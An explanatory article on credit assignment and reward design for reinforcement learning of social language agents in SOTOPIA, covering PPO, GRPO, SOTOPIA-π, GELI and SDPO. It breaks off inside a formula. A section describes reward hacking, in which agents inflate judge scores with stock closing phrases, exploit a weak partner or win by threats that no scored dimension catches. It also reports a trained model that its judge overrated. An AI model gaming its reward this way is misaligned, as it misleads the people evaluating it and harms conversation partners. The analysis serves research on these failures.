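# Utterance-level credit assignment and multi-dimensional rewards for reinforcement learning of social language agents

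## Why credit is hard to assign in a conversation

Utterance-level credit assignment means working out how much each remark in a conversation contributed to the outcome. The problem arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to train language models for social tasks such as haggling over a price, persuading someone or dividing up work. The model holds many conversations, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Usually each conversation gets a single score, which doesn't show how much each remark raised or lowered it.

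Researchers have tried two remedies, often together. They turn the single score into a separate reward for each utterance, and score several qualities of the conversation (progress towards the speaker's goal, the state of the relationship, the knowledge gained) instead of one. Most of the experiments use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where language models play characters with private goals and another model, the judge, scores the finished conversation.

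Suppose Ana wants her flatmate to take her Saturday cleaning shift. She (1) asks about his exam, (2) finds out which days he is free, (3) proposes a swap and (4) thanks him when he agrees. The judge gives the episode 9 out of 10 for how fully Ana achieved her goal.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from each state to a probability for every possible action. In Ana's case the policy is the language model that speaks for her, an action is one utterance, and an episode is one complete conversation. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant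 rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In Lambert's first example, a thermostat earns one point at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target, so good and bad actions affect the reward almost at once. Ana's model earns nothing until the conversation is over. Without discounting, the return from each of her four remarks onward is 9.

Ordinary training from human feedback avoids this difficulty because each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In a conversation, what Ana says affects the flatmate's reply, which she then has to respond to.

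Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well and lowers the probability of those that turned out badly. Outcomes have to be compared with what was expected, because a 9 is a poor score in a scenario where everybody scores 10. The advantage is the return that followed an action minus the return expected in that situation. Subtracting the expected return makes individual learning steps less noisy without changing their average direction.

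The two algorithms that recur in this field differ in where the expectation comes from. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which usually relies on a learned value function $V(s)$, a forecast of the return from state $s$. In one common form the advantage of an action is the change in the forecast, plus any reward on the spot:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

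Suppose the forecast for Ana's conversation is 4 before she speaks, then rises to 5 after the exam question, 6 once she knows his free days and 9 when he accepts the swap. With no discount, her remarks receive credits of +1, +1, +3 and, for the thanks, 0. PPO can therefore credit each remark separately even though the only reward comes at the end, provided the forecast is reasonably accurate. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that training an accurate forecast for a language model is notoriously difficult. PPO also limits how much it changes a policy in one update, by removing the incentive to move an action's probability more than, say, 20 percent away from its old value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

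GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the forecast. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in the original experiments), and each answer competes with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward covers the whole answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. GRPO saves memory by not using a value function, but Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages when the scores are close together. This could amplify noise when a language model is the judge. In a group with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9, the 9 gets an advantage of about 1.7. In a group with scores of 9, 4, 8 and 3, it gets only about 1.2, although it is much further above the average.

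In a conversation, researchers also have to choose whether the group consists of whole conversations that start from the same scenario or alternative remarks at the same point in one conversation. To compare alternative remarks, they need a score for what Ana has just said before they know how the conversation will end. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict rewards, can supply that score. Researchers train it on people's preferences between answers in ordinary chatbot training, and on the worth of earlier utterances in the dialogue work.

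### Four remarks and one score

The simplest way to use the judge's score of 9 is to give it to all four remarks. Suppose a model plays Ana's scenario four times and the judge's scores average 6. The last column gives each conversation's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Conversation | Asks about exam | Asks about free days | Request | Thanks him | Score | Advantage of every remark |
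|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | swap | yes | 9 | +3 |
| B | yes | yes | flat demand | yes | 4 | −2 |
| C | yes | no | swap | yes | 8 | +2 |
| D | no | no | flat demand | yes | 3 | −3 |

Conversation A alone shows almost nothing about which remarks helped, since the thanks gain as much credit as the swap. In B, the friendly question about the exam loses as much as the demand that spoiled the conversation. Over all four conversations, the swap gets a total of +5, the flat demand −5 and the thanks 0, so equal credit is not wrong on average. But it requires many conversations, because the model can separate the remarks only by training on them in many different combinations.

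Four conversations are clearly too few to separate the effects of individual utterances. The exam question gets +3 here, but mostly because it appeared in both conversations with a swap. B and D, the two conversations without a swap, differ by only one point. In real training, the same wording rarely recurs and the partner's replies vary between runs, so separating these effects takes far longer than in a small table. Zhang cites RAGEN, a 2025 study of multi-turn agents, in which models that received only sparse feedback on whole episodes settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Zhang treats this as a failure in one study rather than a general rule about long episodes, which seems right.

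### What Ana cannot see

Giving each remark its own credit would help, but part of what determined the outcome never appears in the conversation. The standard description of such a situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of that state. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, describe dialogue in these terms, and the parts fit Ana's case as follows:

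- The state is the whole social situation, including the flatmate's own plans for Saturday, his worry about the exam and any grudge over the last time he covered for her.
- The observation is what reaches Ana: the dialogue so far and its setting, without his private goals, beliefs or emotions.
- The action is her next utterance, which in SOTOPIA can also be a smile or a hug.
- The transition is the change in the situation after her remark and his response.
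- The reward reflects how well the interaction went with respect to her private goal.

Algorithms such as GRPO, in their usual form, do not model a hidden state. Yu and colleagues therefore take the common shortcut of treating the dialogue history and the agent's own goal as the full state. This simplification is fairly mild for choosing the next remark, because the agent has no other information when it chooses.

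The shortcut loses information needed to evaluate a remark. For example, two flatmates may have typed the same words so far, though one is relaxed and the other quietly resentful. Ana's proposal leads to a final score of 9 with the first and 3 with the second. The shortcut treats both cases as the same state, with an expected score of 6, so the same proposal is credited with +3 in one case and −3 in the other. The model will slowly learn what works on the average flatmate in its training data, but it gets no direct signal that it should have found out which flatmate it had.

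Zhang separates three cases that are often hard to tell apart after a bad outcome. The agent may have known enough and chosen poorly. It may have lacked a fact that no available action could have uncovered. Or it may have been right to gather information even though the immediate result was negative. Most current methods do not draw these distinctions. The distinctions matter for Ana because her question about his free days gains her nothing by itself but makes a workable offer possible.

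In the worst case, the text does not even show whether a remark helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which is easy to adapt to the flatmate example. Suppose researchers collect transcripts of people asking such favours in person. The speakers asked about the exam whenever the flatmate sounded worried, which was half the time, skipped the question otherwise, and always succeeded. The transcripts leave out the tone of voice. If the question would have pleased everybody and skipping it would have failed with the worried flatmates, asking is worth +½, with success counting as 1. If skipping it would have done no harm and asking would have irritated the calm flatmates, asking is worth −½. The transcripts are the same in both cases. A model that picks its remarks from the text alone avoids this problem, since its choices cannot depend on a mood that the text does not show.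 By trying different remarks many times, it can at least estimate their average effect.

### Late effects, mixed success and the contrast with mathematics

Timing would make credit hard to assign even if the flatmate hid nothing. Ana's question about the exam brings no visible progress when she asks it. If it helps, it does so two remarks later, when the flatmate is in a mood to consider a swap. A scorer that read the conversation only up to the first remark might classify the question as small talk. A scorer that looked only at the remark just before the agreement would give all the credit to the proposed swap.

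Success in a conversation also has more than one component. Ana's relationship with this man matters too, because she will go on living with him. If she had threatened to tell the landlord about his unpaid bill, he might still have taken the shift, and a judge that looked only at her goal could have given the same 9. Yu and colleagues observe that some utterances advance the task, while others build rapport or keep the conversation going. A single score doesn't distinguish these contributions. Separate scores do, but someone then has to decide how to weight them when combining them into one reward.

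Mathematics is easier on all these points. A checker can compare the final answer with the correct one, and it can often check the steps too, because an algebraic manipulation is either valid or not. In a conversation, whether a request for clarification was helpful depends on the context and on who is judging. A correct solution also normally needs correct steps, whereas in an example from Yu and colleagues, a negotiator's misleading claim helps to secure a better deal.

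In mathematics, where steps can be checked, researchers have been able to reward individual steps rather than give a single reward at the end. Math-Shepherd takes a partial solution, samples several continuations and labels the latest step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. In the experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding only the final answer. But step labels can be wrong even in mathematics. The same paper reports that about 20 percent of the annotations in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset carefully labelled by well-trained people, are incorrect.

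Researchers could try the continuation method on Ana's conversation by restarting it after her first remark and playing it out ten times. This is impossible with a human flatmate but feasible with a language model, because the experimenter controls the prompt containing the flatmate's private goal, even though Ana's model cannot read it. Each restart requires generating more conversation, and the judge still has to score the outcome because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

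### How finely to divide the credit

Zhang defines the credit for an utterance as the difference between the expected outcome if the agent says what it did say and the expected outcome if it says something else from the same starting point, with the rest of the conversation proceeding under the same rules. Credit therefore depends on which alternative is chosen for comparison. The question about the exam may deserve a good deal of credit compared with an abrupt demand, but none compared with a question about his weekend. A language model that reads the transcript afterwards and rates the remarks is predicting this difference, not measuring it. Its ratings may be useful, but they are unproven as statements about cause until someone compares them with actual reruns of the conversation.

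One can ask about credit at several levels of detail, and Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers up to the end of July 2026, arranges methods accordingly:

- Token level: each word or piece of a word has its own credit. PPO works here when its value function makes a forecast at every token.
- Segment level: the unit is a meaningful stretch within one answer, such as a single step of a proof.
- Turn level: the unit is one complete response by the model. In dialogue this is the utterance.
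- Episode level: everything the model produced shares one credit, as in GRPO with a single final reward.

In conversation, the utterance is a natural unit for credit, between the single token and the whole episode. The flatmate hears Ana's remark only once she has finished it, so no new information about him can arrive partway through, and he responds to the remark as a whole. Token-level credit would require deciding whether "exam" or "how" won him over, which is more detail than anyone can judge. Episode-level credit brings back the problem shown in the table above. Some evidence from other tasks supports the middle level. Turn-PPO, which treats each complete response as one action, was more stable than ordinary PPO and ended with better results in a simulated web shop and in the puzzle game Sokoban. Zhang reads this as support for turns as a useful unit in those two settings only.

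Utterance-level credit still gives every part of a remark the same score. If Ana proposes the swap and adds a sour comment about the state of the kitchen in the same remark, training reinforces or discourages both together.

Fairly little work has been done at this level, at least where several models interact. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists eight units that can be given credit, from the token to the whole team, and sorts 84 papers and systems by the unit they use. Twenty-three assign credit to whole agents, five to turns and two to single messages. Only one of those two estimates what would have happened without the message. The collection is curated and stops in early May 2026, so the counts are only a rough guide.

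### Three forms of reward hacking

More detailed rewards give a model more to learn from, but they also make reward hacking easier. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert discusses it as a form of over-optimization and distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that hacks its reward may also score well on new examples if they are scored by the same faulty measure. Chatbots, for example, have learned to write long, confident answers that score well without helping users.

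In social training reward hacking takes three forms, and a different test exposes each.

A model can learn to exploit a single judge. Ana's model might learn to close with "I'm so glad we settled this" because this raises the score, even if the flatmate has only said that he will think about it. The obvious test is to have other judges, preferably including people, score the same conversations. Lambert describes an early version of this test from chatbot training, in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's.

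A model can also exploit a weakness in one partner. Suppose the language model playing the flatmate gives in to any request made three times. Ana's model will learn to repeat itself. The judge's score is correct because the flatmate did agree, so only changing the partner, not the judge, would expose the problem.

Finally, a model can neglect qualities that nobody scores. If the reward counts only Ana's goal, the threat about the unpaid bill is a good strategy. It may succeed with every partner, and every judge asked only about that goal will confirm the success. Someone has to measure the relationship as well to notice the damage. Yu and colleagues define reward hacking as gains that hold only for a particular partner or a particular evaluator, or that fail to carry over to people. Neglect of this kind can fall outside all three parts of that definition.

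## SOTOPIA, the simulated environment where these agents are trained and scored

Researchers built SOTOPIA to test language models and only later began to train them in it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how well a model could pursue a goal in conversation with someone whose own goal was hidden from it. They had GPT-4 write scenarios and characters, corrected the results by hand and discarded about a tenth of the scenarios, which left 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Sixty of the scenarios are everyday social situations, and the other thirty involve haggling over second-hand goods or finding out which friends two people have in common. Each scenario comes with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

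### One blanket, two campers

In one scenario, two friends, William and Mia, are camping when the temperature drops sharply. They have only one blanket. William's goal is to keep it for himself, and Mia's is to persuade him to share it. One language model plays William and another plays Mia, and neither model's instructions include the other character's goal.

Every character has a profile with an age, an occupation, a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. How much of the profile another character can see depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing. The model playing Mia can therefore use William's personality, but it has to infer why he might refuse.

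The characters take turns. At each turn, the model receives the scenario, its own character's profile and goal, the visible part of the other character's profile, and the conversation so far. It then chooses to speak, communicate without words (a smile or a hug), do something physical such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. An episode ends when one character leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could finish most of the tasks within it.

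Mia asks for the blanket, and William answers that he needs it more. She suggests sharing, which would keep both of them warmer. He says he isn't comfortable being that close to her. Mia says she'll put on more clothes and moves away, and the episode ends. She has missed her goal, and the friendship seems worse than before.

### Seven scores and their average

When the episode ends, the judge scores each character on seven dimensions. For each dimension, it writes its reasoning and then gives a whole-number score.

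| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (GOAL) | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability (BEL) | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in keeping with its profile |
| Knowledge (KNO) | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship (REL) | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the character's standing, improved or suffered |
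| Financial and material benefits (FIN) | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now or in the long run |
| Secret (SEC) | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away a secret or a hidden intention |
| Social rules (SOC) | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |

The last two dimensions have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping secrets and obeying rules as the least one can expect.

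Papers usually report the goal score and the plain average of all seven dimensions. Each dimension's range spans ten points, but zero is the worst possible score for the goal, a neutral one for the relationship and the best possible one for secrets. The average can therefore range from −4.3 to 5.7, rather than from 0 to 10. GPT-4's average of 3.3 in the original study may look low, but it is only 2.4 points below the maximum.

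The average also depends mostly on the dimensions that vary most in practice. Among the four models Zhou and colleagues compared, the goal score rose from 4.10 for the weakest to 7.62 for the strongest, and believability rose from 6.17 to 9.28. These two dimensions account for about two thirds of the difference in the overall average. The scores for secrets all lay between −0.14 and −0.07. GPT-4 had the best average but tied for the worst score on secrets.

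Rare but serious failures barely affect the average score. If a model gives away a critical secret in one conversation out of ten and gets −10 each time, its average falls by only 0.14, which one extra point of believability per conversation would offset.

Very different conversations can also have the same average score. Mia's polite failure might earn her 1 for the goal, 9 for believability, 2 for knowledge, −1 for the relationship and 0 for the rest, for an average of 1.6. If she instead threatens to drive off and leave William on the mountain, and he shares the blanket, she might get 10 for the goal, 8 for believability, 2 for knowledge and 1 for material benefit, but −4 for the relationship and −6 for social rules, which also averages 1.6.

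### How closely the first judge agreed with people

The original judge was GPT-4. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues had two people rate each of 222 episodes under the same instructions. Only 43 of 235 candidates passed the qualifying test for raters, and even they agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's scores and people's scores rise and fall exactly together. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for the goal, 0.62 for financial benefits, 0.56 for the relationship and 0.45 for believability. It was only 0.33 for knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 for secrets. When people played the characters, the correlation rose to 0.78 for the goal but fell to 0.34 for financial benefits and 0.27 for believability.

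The correlations for secrets and social rules are low partly because nearly all the scores are close to zero, which leaves little variation to compare. But the judge was also too lenient on these two dimensions, often scoring well above the range of the human ratings. The weak result for knowledge matters because Yu and colleagues later made knowledge one of the three qualities rewarded in Sotopia-RL. They used a newer judge, so the figure of 0.33 doesn't directly apply to their work.

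Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the judge by describing what each part of a scale meant. The correlation for the goal stayed at 0.71, but the correlation for social rules dropped from 0.33 to −0.59. When Llama 2, an open model from Meta, served as the judge, its correlation for the goal was only 0.24. The validation therefore applies only to one model with one set of instructions, and any other judge needs to be validated separately.

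### The hard scenarios and the choice of partner

SOTOPIA-hard consists of tasks on which GPT-4 could fall far short of what some model might achieve. For each task, Zhou and colleagues estimated the highest score any model might reach, as an average plus three standard deviations, and subtracted the lowest score GPT-4 might plausibly get, its average minus three standard deviations. If the best model averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and GPT-4 averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5. If GPT-4's standard deviation were 1.5, the gap would be 8. A task can therefore count as hard because GPT-4 did badly or because its scores varied widely.

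The original SOTOPIA-hard set had the 20 tasks with the largest gaps. Later papers describe it as 14 scenarios. The two counts are compatible because the same scenario with a different pair of characters counts as a separate task.

People did better than GPT-4 on these tasks. Their goal score averaged 6.15 when they talked to each other and 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when it talked to people. In one bargaining scenario, GPT-4 had a target price of $454 and opened by offering exactly that, so any concession would take it over its target. A person with the same target opened at $400. GPT-4 also averaged 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

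The number of conversations used to compute a SOTOPIA score varies by paper. Yu and colleagues use 180 conversations for the 90 scenarios (two pairs of characters each) and 140 for the 14 hard ones (ten pairs each). *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports 450 and 70 conversations when a model talks to itself. When the partner is GPT-4o, it runs every task twice so that each side speaks first once, which brings the totals to 900 and 140.

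The trained model usually either plays both characters, which is called self-play, or talks to a fixed partner, a model that doesn't change, most often GPT-4o. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses both arrangements. The choice matters because a character's score depends heavily on the other character. In the original study, for example, GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring the question. In self-play, a score can rise simply because training has made the partner more helpful. A fixed partner rules out that explanation, but the trained model may then have learned what works on GPT-4o in particular.

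### SOTOPIA-π: imitate, then repeat what worked

SOTOPIA-π was the first method for training agents in this environment, and it did not divide credit among utterances. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed it to bring Mistral-7B, a small open model, up to the level of GPT-4. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new tasks, none of which appeared in the test, and models played each task ten times with different pairs of characters.

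In the first stage, behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral-7B learned to imitate the conversations. In the second, self-reinforcement, the resulting model played both characters and learned from the best of its own conversations. GPT-4 scored every conversation on goal completion, and Wang and colleagues used the scores to select the training data. For cloning, they kept at least the two best per task for each character, plus any others that scored well enough. For self-reinforcement, they kept the top 20 percent for each task.

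They then made each turn of these conversations into a training example. In one example, Samuel wants Mia to come on a weekend trip, and she has just declined. The input contains his goal, both profiles and the dialogue so far, with "Unknown" in place of Mia's goal and secrets. The output is his next remark, in which he points out that they could share the costs.

Selection works on whole conversations, so every remark in a chosen conversation counts equally as a good example, whether it is Ana's thanks or her offer of a swap. The model never trains on the rejected conversations, so it learns nothing from them.

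Training still raised the scores. Over all 90 scenarios, the judge gave the original Mistral-7B an average goal score of 5.07. Cloning raised this to 7.27, and both stages together raised it to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's score. Self-reinforcement alone reached only 5.83, so most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4. On the hard scenarios, the fully trained model averaged 5.34 over 140 conversations, compared with 5.92 for GPT-4.

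In these experiments, training towards the goal alone also improved other qualities and did not lead the agent to damage the relationship to get its way. On hard scenarios, people rated the fully trained model 2.05 points higher than the original for believability, 1.91 higher for the relationship and 1.11 higher for social rules. The knowledge rating barely changed (−0.14).

### The judge overrates the models it helped to train

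Wang and colleagues collected goal scores from both the judge and people for 28 hard conversations per model. The correlations come from the same comparison.

| Model | Judge | People | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
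| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The judge rated the fully trained model almost as high as GPT-4, but people rated it about a point below GPT-4. People scored it 1.40 points higher than the original Mistral-7B, while the judge scored it 2.46 points higher. The correlation also fell to 0.58, which shows that the judge was worse at telling this model's good conversations from its bad ones.

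Wang and colleagues link the growing gap to training on the judge's own scores, which would make it an early case of a model exploiting its judge. Something else seems to have contributed too, because most of the gap in the table appeared with cloning. Self-reinforcement alone also relied on the judge's scores, but it left a gap no larger than GPT-4's. Mistral-7B may have picked up GPT-4's manner of speaking faster than its skill, and a GPT-4 judge may have mistaken that manner for skill. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

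The sample of 28 conversations is also too small to settle much about the size of the effects. In the human ratings, the fully trained model's lead over the original model in goal score just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its deficit against GPT-4 fell well short of it (p = 0.21). Wang and colleagues also re-collected about a fifth of the ratings because two raters had strongly disagreed, for instance by more than five points on the goal score. This makes the human scores look more consistent than people's first judgements were. Later work has found the same overrating by the judge. For Sotopia-RL, Yu and colleagues report a score of 7.81 from the judge and 5.89 from people.

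Another problem is that the trained model may have learned to reach agreement partly by giving way. GPT-3.5 played the other character throughout, and its human-rated goal score rose from 2.98 against the original Mistral-7B to 5.55 against the fully trained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that both sides were getting what they wanted more often. But the trained model scored lower than its partner, 4.29 to 5.55, whereas GPT-4 scored higher than the same partner, 5.25 to 3.64.

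### The judges of 2026

The original validation and the SOTOPIA-π results are both about a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. Researchers have since used various other models. *SAVOIR*, from April 2026, uses GPT-4o, as Yu and colleagues did the year before. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses GPT-5-Chat with the same seven dimensions and ranges, both to reward the model during training and to evaluate it afterwards.

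In *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two judges score the same dialogues. Their method gives a model written strategies drawn from earlier conversations, without changing its weights. On the hard scenarios, the model without these strategies scored 5.06 on the goal dimension with Qwen3.8-Max as judge and 4.39 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Switching judges changed the score by 0.67, more than adding the strategies did under either judge.

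*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses its own instructions for the judge, which must give explicit evidence from the dialogue and a verdict of success or failure on the goal. On 100 dialogues, the judge's scores had correlations with human scores of 0.93 for the goal and 0.95 for the relationship, far above those reported in 2024. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out overrating. A judge that scored every dialogue 1.5 points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them, and if it overrated only trained models, it would exaggerate the gains from training.

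## GELI and SDPO: scoring turns from listeners' reactions, and training on segments

SOTOPIA-π treated every remark in a successful conversation as equally good. Two other early methods were meant to identify the remarks that most affected the outcome. GELI, from 2024, used recordings of conversations between real people and the ratings they gave afterwards. SDPO, from 2025, used SOTOPIA and compared short stretches of better and worse conversations.

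### Splitting one rating among 160 turns

*Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes and about 160 turns. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall, on a scale up to 100. About 77 percent of the ratings were 70 or higher.

The technique for dividing such a rating is called return decomposition. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model $r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, which reads the conversation so far ($s_t$) and the next utterance ($a_t$), so that its outputs over a whole conversation add up to the rating $R$. Training minimises the average squared error:

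$$L_{GE} = \Big(R - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

A single conversation can't show how much each remark contributed, because countless splits add up to the same total. Fitting the same reward model to many conversations narrows the possibilities. Ana's four conversations, with scores of 9, 4, 8 and 3, show how this works if each kind of remark has a fixed reward. A and C differ only in the question about free days, so that question is worth 1. B contains both of Ana's questions and D contains neither, and their scores also differ by 1, so the question about the exam is worth 0. The swap is worth 5 more than the flat demand. Equal credit gave the exam question +3, which the decomposition corrects to 0.

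But it can't determine how much the thanks are worth. Ana thanked her flatmate in all four conversations, so the scores fit equally well if the thanks are worth 0 and the swap 8, or if the thanks are worth 3 and the swap 5. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with 500 training conversations and only one rating for every 160 or so turns.

Scoring every turn at each training step also takes a lot of computation. GELI therefore used an existing method, randomized return decomposition, which scores a random sample of $K$ out of $T$ turns and multiplies the sum of their scores by $T/K$. With 32 sampled turns, the predicted ratings had a typical error of 13.1 points, compared with 15.7 for guessing the average rating every time, so the reward model had learned only a little. Two other decomposition methods did worse than guessing the average. The rewards from randomized decomposition also barely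 varied from one turn to the next, so they are a poor guide to what remarks to repeat.

### The listener's face as a second source

Lee and colleagues used the video to choose among the possible splits. A classifier examined the listener's expression in response to each utterance and produced a label $f_t$, which was 1 for a happy face and 0 for anything else. A second loss trains the reward model to predict this label, and a weight $\lambda$ balances the two:

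$$L_{LI} = \big(f_t - r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\big)^2 \qquad L_{GELI} = \lambda L_{GE} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{LI}$$

The name GELI comes from "global explicit" feedback, meaning the rating, and "local implicit" feedback, meaning the listener's facial expression. Their scales are compatible, since a rating of 80 spread over 160 turns is half a point per turn, midway between the two labels. The reward model is BART, a small language model that reads only text. It needs the video only during its own training.

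Trained with both losses, GELI's reward model gave an average of 0.507 to utterances that listeners met with a happy face and 0.444 to the rest, a difference of 0.063. Training on the session ratings alone produced a difference of 0.007. Training on faces alone produced a difference of 0.256, but the rewards missed the session rating by about 39 points. GELI missed it by 13.3 points, almost the same as training on ratings alone.

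Lee and colleagues also asked people to read the text and judge whether the next remark would make the listener feel good. The readers' judgements differed by only 0.087 between remarks that had drawn a happy face and remarks that hadn't. So even people can infer only a little about the listener's reaction from the text.

### How people judged the replies

Next, Lee and colleagues used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. During training, the model read an excerpt from a human conversation and wrote one reply, which the reward model scored, so it never carried on a conversation of its own.

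Crowd workers then saw excerpts with replies from several sources and ticked every reply that fitted a description. The table gives the percentage of replies they ticked, except for "specific" and "sensible", where it gives the percentage they did not mark as failing.

| Source of the reply | Makes the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no further training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
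| Trained on split ratings only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Trained on faces only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| GELI | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| The person in the recording | 16.3 | 17.3 | 82.7 | 85.3 |

Only the combination of both signals clearly improved on the original model. The combination also did better on SODA, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, but by a smaller margin, with 74.0 percent against 70.0 percent for positive feelings.

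The last row of the table casts doubt on the measure. The real replies scored higher than the untrained model's for being specific and sensible, but about 10 points lower on the other two questions, perhaps because they are transcripts of speech, full of "um" and "uh huh". The crowd workers judged single written replies as outsiders, whereas the reward was supposed to reflect how a participant felt after half an hour of talk. They also often disagreed. A new annotator who repeated the task gave the same answer 61 percent of the time, while two people who each ticked 30 to 40 percent of the boxes at random would agree on 52 to 58 percent.

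Lee and colleagues trained each dialogue model only once, and a later comparison found a smaller effect. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports new ratings on CANDOR. GELI scored 25.7 percent for positive feelings and the original Llama 2 scored 22.0, a lead of less than 4 points, compared with almost 18 earlier. GELI's replies were also sensible less often than the original model's (87.0 percent against 94.3).

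### Between one turn and a whole conversation

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, used neither human listeners nor a reward model. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Training makes the better answer $y^w$ more probable relative to the worse answer $y^l$, and it measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{ref}$:

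$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid h)}{\pi_{ref}(y^w \mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid h)}{\pi_{ref}(y^l \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Once the pairs exist, training needs no new conversations and no scores.

Researchers have to decide how much of a conversation to treat as one answer. In the original abstract of *SDPO*, Kong and colleagues call single turns "overly fine-grained" and whole conversations "too coarse-grained". Success usually takes several good turns in a row, and they found that training on one turn left the probabilities of the later ones almost unchanged. Training on whole conversations treats every turn in the worse conversation as bad, including the harmless ones. If the better conversation started from scratch, the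 agent's partner may also have behaved differently from the beginning, so the agent may not be responsible for the higher score.

As a compromise, SDPO trains on segments, which are short runs of turns by both speakers. The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The resulting agent talked to itself and to GPT-4o in the training scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, and every conversation in which it scored below 7 on its goal became a candidate for repair.

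In one of these, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, and Amara would rather spend the weekend in the city. Isabelle praises campfires, suggests a nearby campsite and finally settles for a hotel close to a park. Her goal score is 2. The repair takes three steps:

1. GPT-4o looks for the faulty turn, one that matters for the goal and could have been better. It picks turn 3, the campsite suggestion.
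2. The agent restarts the conversation just before that turn and plays it to the end five times. Kong and colleagues keep the version with the highest goal score, using the relationship score to break ties, and discard the case if nothing improved. In the best version, Isabelle accepts the park and proposes a single easy night of camping for later. Amara is willing to try it, and the score rises to 6.
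3. GPT-4o selects the part of the new conversation that explains the improvement, starting from the first changed remark. In this example it selects turns 3 to 5, which are two remarks by Isabelle and Amara's answer between them. Kong and colleagues then cut a segment of the same length from the old conversation.

The loss has the same form as before, but it adds up the agent's remarks in each segment, from the faulty one onward. It leaves out the partner's words:

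$$L_{SDPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{ref}(y^w_t \mid h^w_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{ref}(y^l_t \mid h^l_t)}\right]\right)$$

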